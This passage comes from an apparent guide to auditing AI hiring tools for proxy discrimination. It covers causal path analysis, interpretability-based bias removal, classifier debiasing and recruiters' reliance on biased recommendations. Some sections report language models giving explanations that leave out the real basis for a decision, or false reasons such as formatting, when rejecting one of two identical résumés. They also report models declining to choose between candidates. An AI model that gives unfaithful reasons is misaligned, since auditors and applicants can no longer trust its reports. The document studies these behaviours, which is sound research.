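The direct effect is how much the tool's output for women would change if it treated them as men but everything else about them stayed the same. The indirect effect is the further change if their qualifications and proxies also became what they would be for men. The two add up to the total effect.

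The indirect effect alone isn't enough for an audit because it combines job-related causes with proxy causes. In a hiring example from *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), gender affects the decision through both education and a hobby. Yu and colleagues therefore split the indirect effect into one part through education and another through the hobby.

Suppose a job requires a certificate, which 50% of the women and 30% of the men have. The résumés may also list the club from the earlier example, which 10% of the women and 60% of the men belong to. The tool gives everyone 50 points, adds 20 for the certificate and 8 for the club, and does not use sex. The table shows the average score for each combination of certificate and club rates.

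| | Women's club rate | Men's club rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women's certificate rate | 60.8 | 64.8 |
| Men's certificate rate | 56.8 | 60.8 |

Women and men both score 60.8 on average, but the total effect is zero only because two effects cancel. Giving women the men's certificate rate would lower their average by 4 points, and giving them the men's club rate would raise it by 4. The women's better qualifications offset a club bonus that has nothing to do with the job.

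Equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates either. Suppose the certificate and the club are unrelated within each group. If the cutoff is 60, everyone with the certificate passes, which is 50% of women and 30% of men. If the cutoff is 75, an applicant needs both the certificate and the club, and only 5% of women and 18% of men pass.

Comparing applicants with equal qualifications would reveal the club's effect here. Among certificate holders, men average 74.8 and women 70.8, a 4-point gap due to the club. The gap would disappear if the auditor also controlled for the club.

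The order in which the auditor changes the certificates and the clubs doesn't matter in this example, but it would if the features interacted. Suppose the club is worth 16 points, but only to people with the certificate. Switching to the men's club rate then adds 4 points while certificates are at the women's rate, but 2.4 once they are at the men's. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 3.2.

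### 60,884 résumés built from population data

To measure these paths, an auditor needs résumés with known demographics and realistic links between group, qualifications and proxies. Real résumé collections usually lack the demographics, and paired tests break the links by design. Yu and colleagues therefore built a collection of 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

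They took the gender, race, age, state and education of real workers aged 18 to 44 from a US Census Bureau survey. They estimated years of experience from a second survey, which follows households over time. They drew first names from official records by gender and age, and surnames by race, then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé. Education and years of experience count as B, and name and state count as R.

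Four language models scored the résumé text from 0 to 100. Four models that can read images, including one of the text models, scored pictures of the résumés with and without a photo of the applicant. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes (gender and race) and four models per format make 120 test cases. Yu and colleagues count an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

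| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé doesn't state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving a total near zero | 6 of 120 |
| Effect only through qualifications | 6 of 120 |
| Effect only through proxies | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

A case can fit more than one pattern or none. In the six cancelling cases, the direct and indirect effects oppose each other, but qualifications and proxies often have opposing effects too. In the published estimates, they have opposite signs in 38 of the 53 cases with both. In nearly all of these 38, qualifications favoured men or white applicants and proxies favoured women or non-white applicants.

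For example, when GPT-4o-mini scored accountants, qualifications raised white applicants' scores by 1.22 points relative to non-white applicants, and proxies lowered them by 1.12. The total effect was 0.12 points, which could be chance, so an auditor who looked only at average scores would have missed both effects.

The total effect was below one point out of 100 in 102 of the 120 cases, so it would matter mainly to applicants close to a cutoff. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

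The labels "only through qualifications" and "only through proxies" are less certain than they sound, because an effect that isn't significant may still exist. For example, one of the six qualification-only cases is Llama 3.1 8B's scoring of teachers by gender. The estimated effect is 0.83 points through qualifications and 0.05 through proxies, but the confidence interval for the proxy effect runs from −0.58 to 0.67, so it could be nearly as large as the qualification effect.

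### A direct effect with no direct path

The table shows a direct effect in 49 of 80 cases. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer gender or race from details such as names or education and use the inference in their scores. This could well happen, but it wouldn't be a direct effect in their graph. If a model infers from the name Emily that an applicant is a woman and changes the score as a result, the effect passes through the name, which belongs to R.

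The models can get information about gender or race only from the text of these résumés, which was generated by rules that use the recorded characteristics. If the analysis accounted for all of those characteristics exactly, the direct effect of gender or race should be zero. A nonzero direct effect therefore suggests that the analysis missed some of what the models could read.

The most likely reason is that Yu and colleagues simplified the details before estimating the effects. They sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and into similar groups for age. They sorted surnames into Asian, Black, white and neutral. They also merged the states into four regions and seven levels of education into three. But the models received the actual name, state and degree.

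Suppose a model gives 4 more points for a bachelor's degree than for an associate's degree, a shorter American qualification, and the analysis puts both in its middle category. If 80% of the men in that category have a bachelor's degree and 60% of the women do, the men will score 0.8 points higher on average. Because the analysis treats their education as equal, it can report this difference as a direct effect of gender. Names can cause the same problem, because a name that belongs to men 76% of the time falls into the same category as one that belongs to men 99% of the time.

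*Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, explains that errors in measuring an intermediate variable usually make the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large. In its example, using a scale with a reliability of 0.80, which researchers often consider acceptable, shrinks the estimated indirect effect by about 20%. If names had a true effect of 5 points and this measurement error were the only problem, the analysis would attribute 4 of those points to names and report the other as a direct effect.

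More data doesn't correct for measurement error in an intermediate variable. *The trouble with triples* (Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill, 2023) simulated genetic data in which the whole effect ran through an intermediate variable measured with error. With 200 observations, the method wrongly found an additional direct effect in 39% of the simulations. With 5,000 observations, the rate rose to as much as 88%, because the extra data strengthened the apparent evidence for the wrong answer.

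Lost detail may not be the only problem, because it would often give the direct and proxy effects the same sign, and in 33 of the 49 cases the estimates have opposite signs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scoring of accountants, the direct effect favours men by 5.3 points, the proxy effect favours women by 6.2, and the total is 1.1. To separate the effect of gender from that of names, the method needs enough women with male-typical names and men with female-typical names. There are few such people, so the estimates depend on guesses about how the model would score them, which could easily produce large errors in opposite directions.

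The 49 cases are therefore weak evidence of direct discrimination. They also make the other counts less reliable, since part of a proxy effect may have been counted as a direct effect. The total effects don't have this problem because they don't depend on how the researchers grouped names or degrees.

An auditor who can run the model can measure these effects by experiment, which is better than estimating them from existing scores. The auditor can write résumés that combine one group's qualifications with the other group's names and states, then have the model score them. The scores fill in the four cells of the certificate-and-club table. For future work, Yu and colleagues suggest building models with a known bias through names or experience and checking whether the method finds it.

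The direct effect makes more sense for résumés with photos, because a face reveals gender and race through neither B nor R. Yu and colleagues report that adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. The largest increase was in InternVL2-8B's scoring of construction labourers, where the advantage for men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. But the published estimates for gender also show the direct effect shrinking in 8 of 20 pairs. The photos came from an image generator that may have varied hairstyles or glasses, so some of the differences may be unrelated to gender. Still, a photo adds risk and is little help in judging whether someone can do the job, so employers should usually leave it out.

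### Who decides which features are job-related

The method can measure a path but can't determine whether it is legitimate. In a hiring example from *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), political belief affects both an applicant's address and their community service, and both affect the decision. The arrows are the same in both cases, and only a judgement about the job makes the address a proxy and the community service an "explaining variable". *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) makes the same point about a path from gender through a test result to a hiring decision, which may or may not be discriminatory depending on the work.

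Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their division is only one plausible choice. An applicant's state might matter for a nurse, because American states license nurses, and a master's degree might be irrelevant for a construction labourer. In the Singapore example, the same gap would look job-related or discriminatory depending on whether Mandarin counts as B or R.

The employer knows the work best, so it should propose the list of job-related features. But it also has an interest in a long list, so independent reviewers should check the list before anyone calculates the effects. If the reviewers can't agree on a feature, the auditor can report the results with the feature counted as job-related and with it counted as a proxy.

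Even a job-related feature can have too much weight. *Mind the Gap* (2024) proposes that a permitted path should add no more disparity to the score than it adds to the real outcome. Suppose differences in certificates raise one group's actual performance by 4 points but raise its scores from the tool by 8. Half of the score gap isn't justified, even though the certificate is job-related. Turning scores into yes-or-no decisions at a cutoff can widen the gap further. The paper distinguishes a "strong" form of business necessity, which doesn't limit this extra widening, from a "weak" form that does.

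### Test relevance against job performance

The best evidence that a feature is job-related is that it predicts how well people do the job. Psychologists call this criterion validity and usually measure it by a correlation, where 0 means the feature doesn't help predict performance and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises decades of such studies. Its table also shows the average difference between white and Black people on each measure, in standard deviations.

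| Measure | Correlation with performance | White–Black difference |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.49 |

If experience and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.07 means that someone in the top half for experience has about a 52% chance of being in the top half for performance. The chance is about 64% for someone who scores in the top half on a structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions.

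*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) found much the same for experience. Across 44 samples with 11,785 workers, experience before hiring had a correlation of 0.06 with performance and didn't predict who would leave. The correlation with performance was hardly higher, at 0.07, for experience in relevant tasks or jobs. Experience was somewhat more predictive when people had just started.

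These results weaken the case for treating everything in PopResume's B as a legitimate qualification. Years of experience seems to create a large racial gap while providing very little information about performance, even though it looks like an obvious qualification. But researchers can measure performance only among people who got the job, and most of them presumably had enough experience to be hired, so the low correlation doesn't show that a complete beginner would do equally well.

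Averages also hide differences between jobs, so it is better for an employer to check its own positions if it can. The employer records a feature at hiring, measures performance later and calculates the correlation. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 190 employees, and for a correlation of 0.07, about 1,600. Small employers have to rely on published research and a careful analysis of what the job involves.

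The measure of performance matters as much as the sample size. If the groups get equally good territories and equally difficult work, sales figures or error rates are safer than managers' ratings, which even membership in the irrelevant club predicted. The employer should also check whether the feature still predicts performance within each group, as Mandarin should if it really helps with sales.

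### Test whether the model rewards better qualifications

A model may fail to reward a feature that is relevant to the job. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. The model should prefer that candidate however much weight each qualification deserves.

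The researchers collected 186 job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the requirements of each. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The screening models could pick either candidate or decline to choose. The table shows how often some of these models picked the stronger candidate. Ranges cover résumés written by two different models.

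| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Llama 3.3 70B scored worst, but 94% of its errors were refusals to choose. Across all the pairs, it picked the weaker candidate about 2% of the time, compared with about 18% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A refusal does less harm if a person then reads both résumés, but an employer that treats it as a tie may lose the better candidate. All the models probably do worse in practice, because their share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points on anonymised real résumés from Reddit.

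Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs with equal qualifications but different signals of race and gender. Most of the models picked a winner in more than 10% of these pairs, sometimes giving false reasons, such as better formatting. When they had to choose, they tended to pick white men least often. Similarly, the later models in the paired tests slightly favoured Black applicants and women.

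In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same approach with 14 Indian job descriptions and four newer open models. They found that the results depended on how the question was asked. When MiniMax-M3 scored applicants for a software job, removing three required skills lowered the average score from 72.0 to 59.5. But when the model had to answer "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted every version every time. When the stronger of two résumés came first, two of the four models picked it less than half the time.

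Both studies define relevance by the job advertisement rather than by job performance. If Duke Power had advertised its diploma requirement, a model that rejected everyone without a diploma would have received a perfect score. Roy and colleagues partly addressed this by asking 15 experts to review the jobs and résumés. The experts agreed with the intended judgements 81% of the time on average, which is fairly good support but still means they disagreed with about one in five. An employer should therefore check its requirements before testing whether a model follows them.

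## Find the proxy inside the model and remove its effect

Most of the tests described so far need only a tool's inputs and outputs. If the employer trained the model itself or downloaded its weights, an auditor can also search the model for the part that stands in for the protected attribute, then try to remove its effect. This is easiest with simple models because they are small enough to search.

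### A component that tracks the group and moves the decision

Datta and colleagues look for proxy use in a model's components, which are its intermediate calculations. In a decision tree, a component could be a whole branch or a single question, such as whether the applicant's postcode is on a certain list. A component counts as proxy use if its association with the protected attribute and its influence on the output both exceed chosen thresholds.

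They measure the association between a component P and an attribute A by normalised mutual information:

association = 1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(P | A) is the uncertainty left in P once you know A, and H(P, A) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if P and A determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. For the club in the worked example, it is about 0.12.

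To measure influence, the auditor takes a random applicant, replaces the component's value with its value for another random applicant, and leaves everything else unchanged. Influence is the share of these swaps that change the decision.

This test can find a proxy even when selection rates are equal. Suppose a tool recommends people from mostly white postcodes only if they seem keen on the job, and people from mostly Black postcodes only if they don't. If half of each group seems keen, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, but the Black applicants it recommends are the ones least likely to accept an offer. If the two kinds of postcode are equally common, swapping postcodes at random changes the decision half the time, so the influence is 0.5. If postcode also predicts race perfectly, the association is 1. Datta and colleagues give a similar example of a bank that hides its use of race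 by offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing.

They also examined the promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US case about exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven. The association with race was 0.051 for the lieutenants' rule and 0.060 for the captains' rule, compared with 0.044 for the combined rule. With so few people, the differences could easily be chance, but a combined rule can dilute an association, just as pooling can hide a gap in selection rates.

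If a person judges a component unacceptable, a repair algorithm replaces part of it, or a nearby part of the model, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. Datta and colleagues tested this on a decision tree that predicted high incomes from a data set of about 48,000 people. They had removed gender, but the tree's first question was about relationship status, which could be "husband" or "wife". The algorithm kept that question and replaced a later one about education with a constant, which greatly reduced the influence of relationship status. An employer might not want this repair, because it removes a question about a qualification and keeps one about marriage.

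The search checks every component, which could take impractically long for a large model, and Datta and colleagues did not extend it to deep neural networks. It can also miss a proxy made of many components that each have little influence. Because the search depends on how the program is written, a programmer could hide a proxy by writing the same rule in another form. This dependence is hard to avoid, since the researchers proved that no definition of proxy use based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once.

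### Searching a linear model

A linear model, which adds up weighted features, allows a more thorough search. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a component as any sum of the form

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

where β is the model's weight on a feature X, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that weight the component includes. Association is the squared correlation between P and the protected attribute. Influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's score. The auditor sets a minimum association, and the algorithm looks for the component with the greatest influence, which took less than a second in their tests. A faster, approximate version overestimates influence, so it can raise false alarms, but it never misses a proxy.

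The search can find clues that are too weak to detect one at a time. In the earlier example with 810 details, a single detail has an influence of about 0.00002 if skill has a standard deviation of 10 points. The component made of all 810 has an influence of 0.18 and an association of 0.9.

Yeom and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 features. The strongest association between any single feature and racial make-up was 0.73, but a component combining 58 features had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions.

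The auditor can also exempt a feature that the employer has justified. The algorithm excuses a component only if the component stops being a proxy without the exempt feature and isn't much more strongly associated with the group than that feature alone. This prevents an employer from using a justified feature to excuse a stronger proxy built around it. Yeom and colleagues advise against association thresholds much above 0.05. Even an association of 0.05 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.22.

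Many auditors would start with feature-importance scores, which standard software can calculate for almost any model. A common method shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and records how much the model's scores change. When features are correlated, this method can overstate or understate a feature's importance. For example, if hundreds of features contain the same information, each one looks unimportant.

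Features can also look important but largely cancel each other out. Suppose a model adds 10 points for each standard deviation of age and subtracts 9 for each standard deviation of years since leaving school, and the two features have a correlation of 0.95. The age term alone has a variance of 100, but the sum of the two terms has a variance of only 10. In the crime model, Yeom and colleagues found a component whose variance was 14.5 times that of the model's output, because other features cancelled most of it.

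Shuffling also creates impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old who left school 30 years ago, and the model's scores for them are irrelevant. An auditor who uses importance scores should shuffle closely related features together.

### Gaps that return with a realistic prompt

No one can search a language model's billions of weights in this way. Employers may try to prevent bias by adding an instruction to the prompt, and auditors may rely on the reasons a model gives for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested both methods in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

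They gave the models 111 real IT résumés, with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, the racial gap averaged over the four instructions was at most about 2 percentage points for the four open models tested.

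The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and text from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this last test, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone.)

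Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants and women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused this, but removing it made little difference, so the cause remains unknown. One of their instructions explicitly warned against both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups.

Gaps also appeared without names. The researchers anonymised the résumés and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over members from Georgetown and Emory. The gaps were up to 7.6 points across this test and another with a very selective employer.

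The paired tests by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran included newer models and found much smaller gaps, so current models may react less. But an anti-bias instruction is easy to add, and an employer may test it with a bare prompt and assume it also works with the prompt used in hiring.

### Reasons that leave out the reason

Karvonen and Marks also used keyword searches and GPT-4o to look for mentions of race or gender in the models' explanations, and found none. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning switched on, changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. None of its reasoning mentioned race or gender either.

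In one of these pairs, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. It described Williams's skills from government work as transferable but Baker's government and military experience as a drawback. It criticised the résumé's format both times. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

Some of the 63 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, with no demographic reason to mention, but inconsistency doesn't explain an overall gap of 10 to 11 points. An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore weak evidence that race played no part. The Singapore results showed that requiring explanations isn't a dependable remedy either.

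### Probing and steering

A language model represents each piece of text as lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from these activations, such as an applicant's gender. Like other recoverability tests, a probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information in its decision.

Steering tests whether changing a model's activations changes its output. The researcher finds a direction that represents a concept, often by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from those for another. If the concept matters to the output, adding this direction to the activations while the model is running should change the output.

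In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used this method to study perceived competence. They compared activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by novices. They then steered three small models while the models decided whether to hire applicants based on 111 IT résumés, each with different names. The table shows the share of applicants hired.

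| Model | Steered towards competence | Not steered | Steered away from competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The competence direction can influence hiring. In a separate task, people asked career questions and mentioned their race, gender or income. These details changed the competence signal, even when the reading level of the models' answers hardly changed. Bias can therefore exist inside a model without appearing in the output being measured.

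The evidence for hidden bias in hiring is much weaker. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. According to the main text, the internal signals differed between groups, but the appendix reports no significant difference. For Gemma 2 9B, the average competence signal was between 67.0 and 67.3 in all four combinations of race and gender. By Datta and colleagues' standard, the direction influences the model's decisions but has no demonstrated association with race or gender, so it isn't a proxy in this task. The test could have missed a moderate gap in hiring rates, since the margins of error were as large as 9 points.

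Steering also can't show what normally drives a decision. In Llama 3 8B, rejected applicants often had a higher competence signal than accepted ones, yet steering away from competence cut the hiring rate by more than half. An auditor should check both whether the signal along a direction differs between groups in real applications and whether steering along that direction changes the decision.

### Editing the model's activations

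Karvonen and Marks used directions for race and gender to remove information from the model. They first calculated the average activations for two groups, took the difference, and scaled it to get a direction u of length 1. They then changed every activation v at every layer as follows:

edited v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose texts with Black names average 2 along the race direction and texts with white names average 4. The edit moves every activation to 3 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

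The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It worked on real résumés even though the researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, although the directions didn't come from texts about colleges. This supports the idea that the models inferred race from an applicant's college, though prestige or some other difference may have contributed.

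The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by only 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

With the realistic prompt, the edit also raised the share of applicants that Gemma 3 12B would interview from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting the bias can't fully explain this increase, though Karvonen and Marks consider it the main cause of such changes. Even if the gaps were 12 points for both race and gender, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would add only about 12 points to the average, less than the 13.5 observed. The researchers didn't test whether the edited model still picked the better candidate.

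An employer that rents a model through an online service usually can't make this edit, because the edit requires access to the model's activations. The edit also works only for attributes someone has found directions for, which in this study were race (Black or white) and gender (male or female). Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier attempt by other researchers that cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

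### Five ways to train the same classifier

An employer that trains its own classifier has more options. The club example can show how they differ if it also includes a certificate that really improves performance by 4 points. Suppose 60% of people in group A=1 and 10% of those in A=0 hold the certificate. These are the same rates as for the club, and the two are unrelated within each group. The groups are equally skilled, and the managers still add 10 undeserved points for everyone in A=1:

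rating = skill + 4·certificate + 10·A + noise

A fair model would give the certificate 4 points and the club none. People in A=1 would still score 2 points higher on average, because more of them have the certificate. The table shows what least squares does instead. In every row, the model also receives an accurate measure of skill.

| Training method | Points for the certificate | Points for the club | Average gap in favour of A=1 |
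|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out A | 8.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Leave out A and the club | 9.5 | none | 4.7 |
| Leave out A and the certificate | none | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Leave out A and force equal average scores | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Include A, then hold it constant when scoring | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

### Deleting the feature

Deleting features is the simplest remedy, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as popular. It makes sense for details irrelevant to the job, such as the background of a video. But in the table, deleting the club raises the certificate's weight from 8.3 to 9.5, because the certificate partly replaces the club as a proxy for A.

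Deleting the certificate as well would close the gap, but the model would lose a real qualification. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who point out that withholding such variables often removes information relevant to the decision. They conclude that avoiding systematic disadvantage requires less accurate decisions. That is true if the label is accurate, but if the label contains the managers' bias, a model that predicts it less well may assess the applicants more accurately.

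*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) shows that deleting a proxy is enough to stop it from affecting the decision if the proxy doesn't cause any of the remaining features. If speaking Mandarin led an applicant to a job at a bank, deleting the languages line wouldn't remove Mandarin's effect on the work history. Even when the condition holds, another feature can still be a proxy for the group, as the certificate is in the table.

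### Forcing equal results without using sex

Another approach uses the protected attribute during training, to penalise or forbid differences between the groups' results, but doesn't give it to the finished model. The model can therefore raise a group's scores only by giving more credit for features that are more common in that group.

In the table, forcing equal average scores makes the model subtract 2 points from club members, although membership has nothing to do with the job. Club members in A=0 lose points because they resemble people in A=1. The certificate also gets only half the weight it should.

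Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, demonstrated this with simulated hiring data for 2,000 people. Past hiring depended only on experience, and men had 11 years on average while women had 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which played no part in past hiring. A standard method for equalising the results gave women a hiring rate of 105% of the men's, but did so by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience were now rejected, while some long-haired men with little experience were hired.

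In the simulation, average hair length differs between men and women by about 9.7 units on the researchers' scale, so a linear model could offset 6 years of experience by counting each unit of hair length as about 0.6 years of experience. A woman with 12 years of experience and hair of length 5 would then score about 15, and a man with 6 years and hair of length 20 would score about 18.

A sensible employer wouldn't give a model hair length, but less obvious features can also stand in for gender. Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme and changed some admitted women's labels to simulate discrimination. The features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The method raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78, but five of the 43 people it newly rejected were women. This approach also gives developers a reason to add features that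 reveal group membership but have no bearing on the job, because such features make equal results easier to achieve.

In the admissions data, separate cutoffs for men and women could bring the ratio close to 1 while reducing accuracy by less than 1% compared with the other method. They also keep the order of applicants within each group. But they treat people differently because of sex, which creates an obvious legal problem. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that methods which equalise results without considering what caused the difference may make the underlying injustice worse.

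### Including the attribute, then holding it constant

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that removes proxy effects but keeps more predictive accuracy than deleting the disputed features. The employer includes the protected attribute when training the model, then gives every applicant the same value for it when scoring.

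To see why this works for the club, compare people with equal skill and the same certificate status. In A=1, the managers add 10 points for club members and non-members alike. In A=0, they add nothing for either. Within each group, the club therefore doesn't help predict the rating, so its weight drops to zero once the model includes A. If the employer then sets A to 0.5 for everyone, the score is

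score = skill + 4·certificate + 0·club + 10·0.5

The last term adds the same 5 points to everyone's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The employer can calculate the score without knowing any applicant's group. Prince and Schwarcz list possible responses to proxy discrimination, including a legal requirement to use models of this general kind, which isolate the predictive power of permitted variables.

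The main practical drawback is that the employer needs to know the protected attribute of the people in its training data. The corrected model will also look less accurate if the employer judges it against the managers' ratings, because it no longer reproduces the bias in those ratings.

The method removes a bias that applies equally to everyone in a group, but it can miss other biases. If the managers also gave 3 extra points to their fellow club members in both groups, club membership would predict ratings within each group and keep a weight of 3. Club members would still benefit unfairly, and so would group A=1, because it has more of them.

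Tschantz points out that ridge regression tends to put weight on every permitted feature that correlates with the label, so it could leave some weight on the club even when the model includes A. An employer can avoid this in a linear model by not penalising the weight on A. In a more flexible model, the effect of A may depend on the other features, so the ranking may change with the value chosen for A. Averaging each applicant's scores over all the values of A is safer than giving everyone the value for men. An employer that only prompts a language model can't use the method, because it doesn't train the model.

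This is usually the best place to start for an employer with a trained classifier and good group data. It can leave a gap in selection rates when the groups' qualifications differ, such as the 2-point gap in the table, so the employer still needs evidence that those qualifications matter for the job.

### Test the repaired model again

A repair can change more than the auditor intended, so the auditor should repeat the earlier tests on applications not used to design the repair. For a linear model, this includes searching for components again, because the weight may have moved to a different feature.

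If the repair changes how many people pass, as editing did for Gemma 3 12B, the employer should first adjust the cutoff so that the old and new models select the same number. Otherwise the impact ratio may change only because the tool has become more or less selective. The auditor should also check how well the new model picks the stronger of two candidates who differ in a real qualification, since a model that has become worse at this may treat groups equally by choosing almost at random.

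For a language model, the paired tests should use the employer's full prompt and include markers that played no part in building the repair. If the repair was built using names, the auditor can test colleges or volunteering. The tests should also cover other protected groups, because a repair for race and gender could change how the model treats older applicants.

The employer should repeat the outcome test once real applicants have used the repaired tool. pymetrics tried to remove bias from its models before employers used them, yet some positions still had large gaps.

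## Check the people who act on the score

A model can pass every test so far and still be part of an unfair process, because a person usually makes the hiring decision with the model's advice. Suppose a model gives a small bonus to members of a rowing club. A recruiter can end up favouring rowers by accepting the model's recommendations, or by reading only the applications at the top of its list. A recruiter who rows may also favour rowers when the model doesn't. The auditor therefore has to test the model and the recruiter together.

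### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how far people follow biased recommendations. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 online participants in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was a decoy with experience for a different job. All the candidates were men, and the résumés signalled race through names and memberships, such as a Black student union.

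Anyone who avoided the decoy had to pick two candidates of one race and one of the other. The researchers recorded how often white candidates were in the majority.

Participants chose without help in the first round. In the other three rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in embedding models or reversed it.

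| Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations shown | 49% | 41% |
| Half | 49% | 54% |
| About three-quarters | 75% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 85% |
| About a quarter | 25% | 23% |
| None | 9% | 14% |

People moved with the tool in both directions. When the bias was moderate, their choices didn't differ significantly from its recommendations.

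The 90% in the table comes from the completely one-sided recommendations, although *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) attributes it to moderately biased ones. It also includes people who would have favoured white candidates anyway, as about half did without recommendations. If participants followed the tool in 81% of rounds and otherwise chose as they did without it, they would produce a white majority in 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.49, or 90%, of rounds. The same assumption gives the 9% in the bottom row.

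The 90% figure is how often white candidates got a majority of the places, which here means two out of three, not their share of all places. At that rate, each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate had a 55% chance, an impact ratio of 0.58. With the moderate bias, the ratio is 0.71, which still fails the four-fifths rule.

The experiment made following the tool easy. Because the four real candidates were about equally good, a participant lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The tool also never recommended the decoy, so it looked competent. A recruiter might overrule a tool that prefers a clearly weaker candidate, but the experiment can't show how often. But participants picked the decoy in 15% of the original rounds, so some weren't reading carefully enough to catch even an obvious mistake. The researchers excluded those rounds.

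Most participants weren't professional recruiters, although people with more hiring experience didn't seem to resist the bias any better.

### What made people less biased

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test, which employers often use in bias training, measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, in this case racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs.

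This is weaker support for bias training than it sounds. None of the individual comparisons was significant. Taking the test first had a significant effect on how participants matched race to job status, not on how closely they followed the recommendations. Their test scores didn't predict their choices either.

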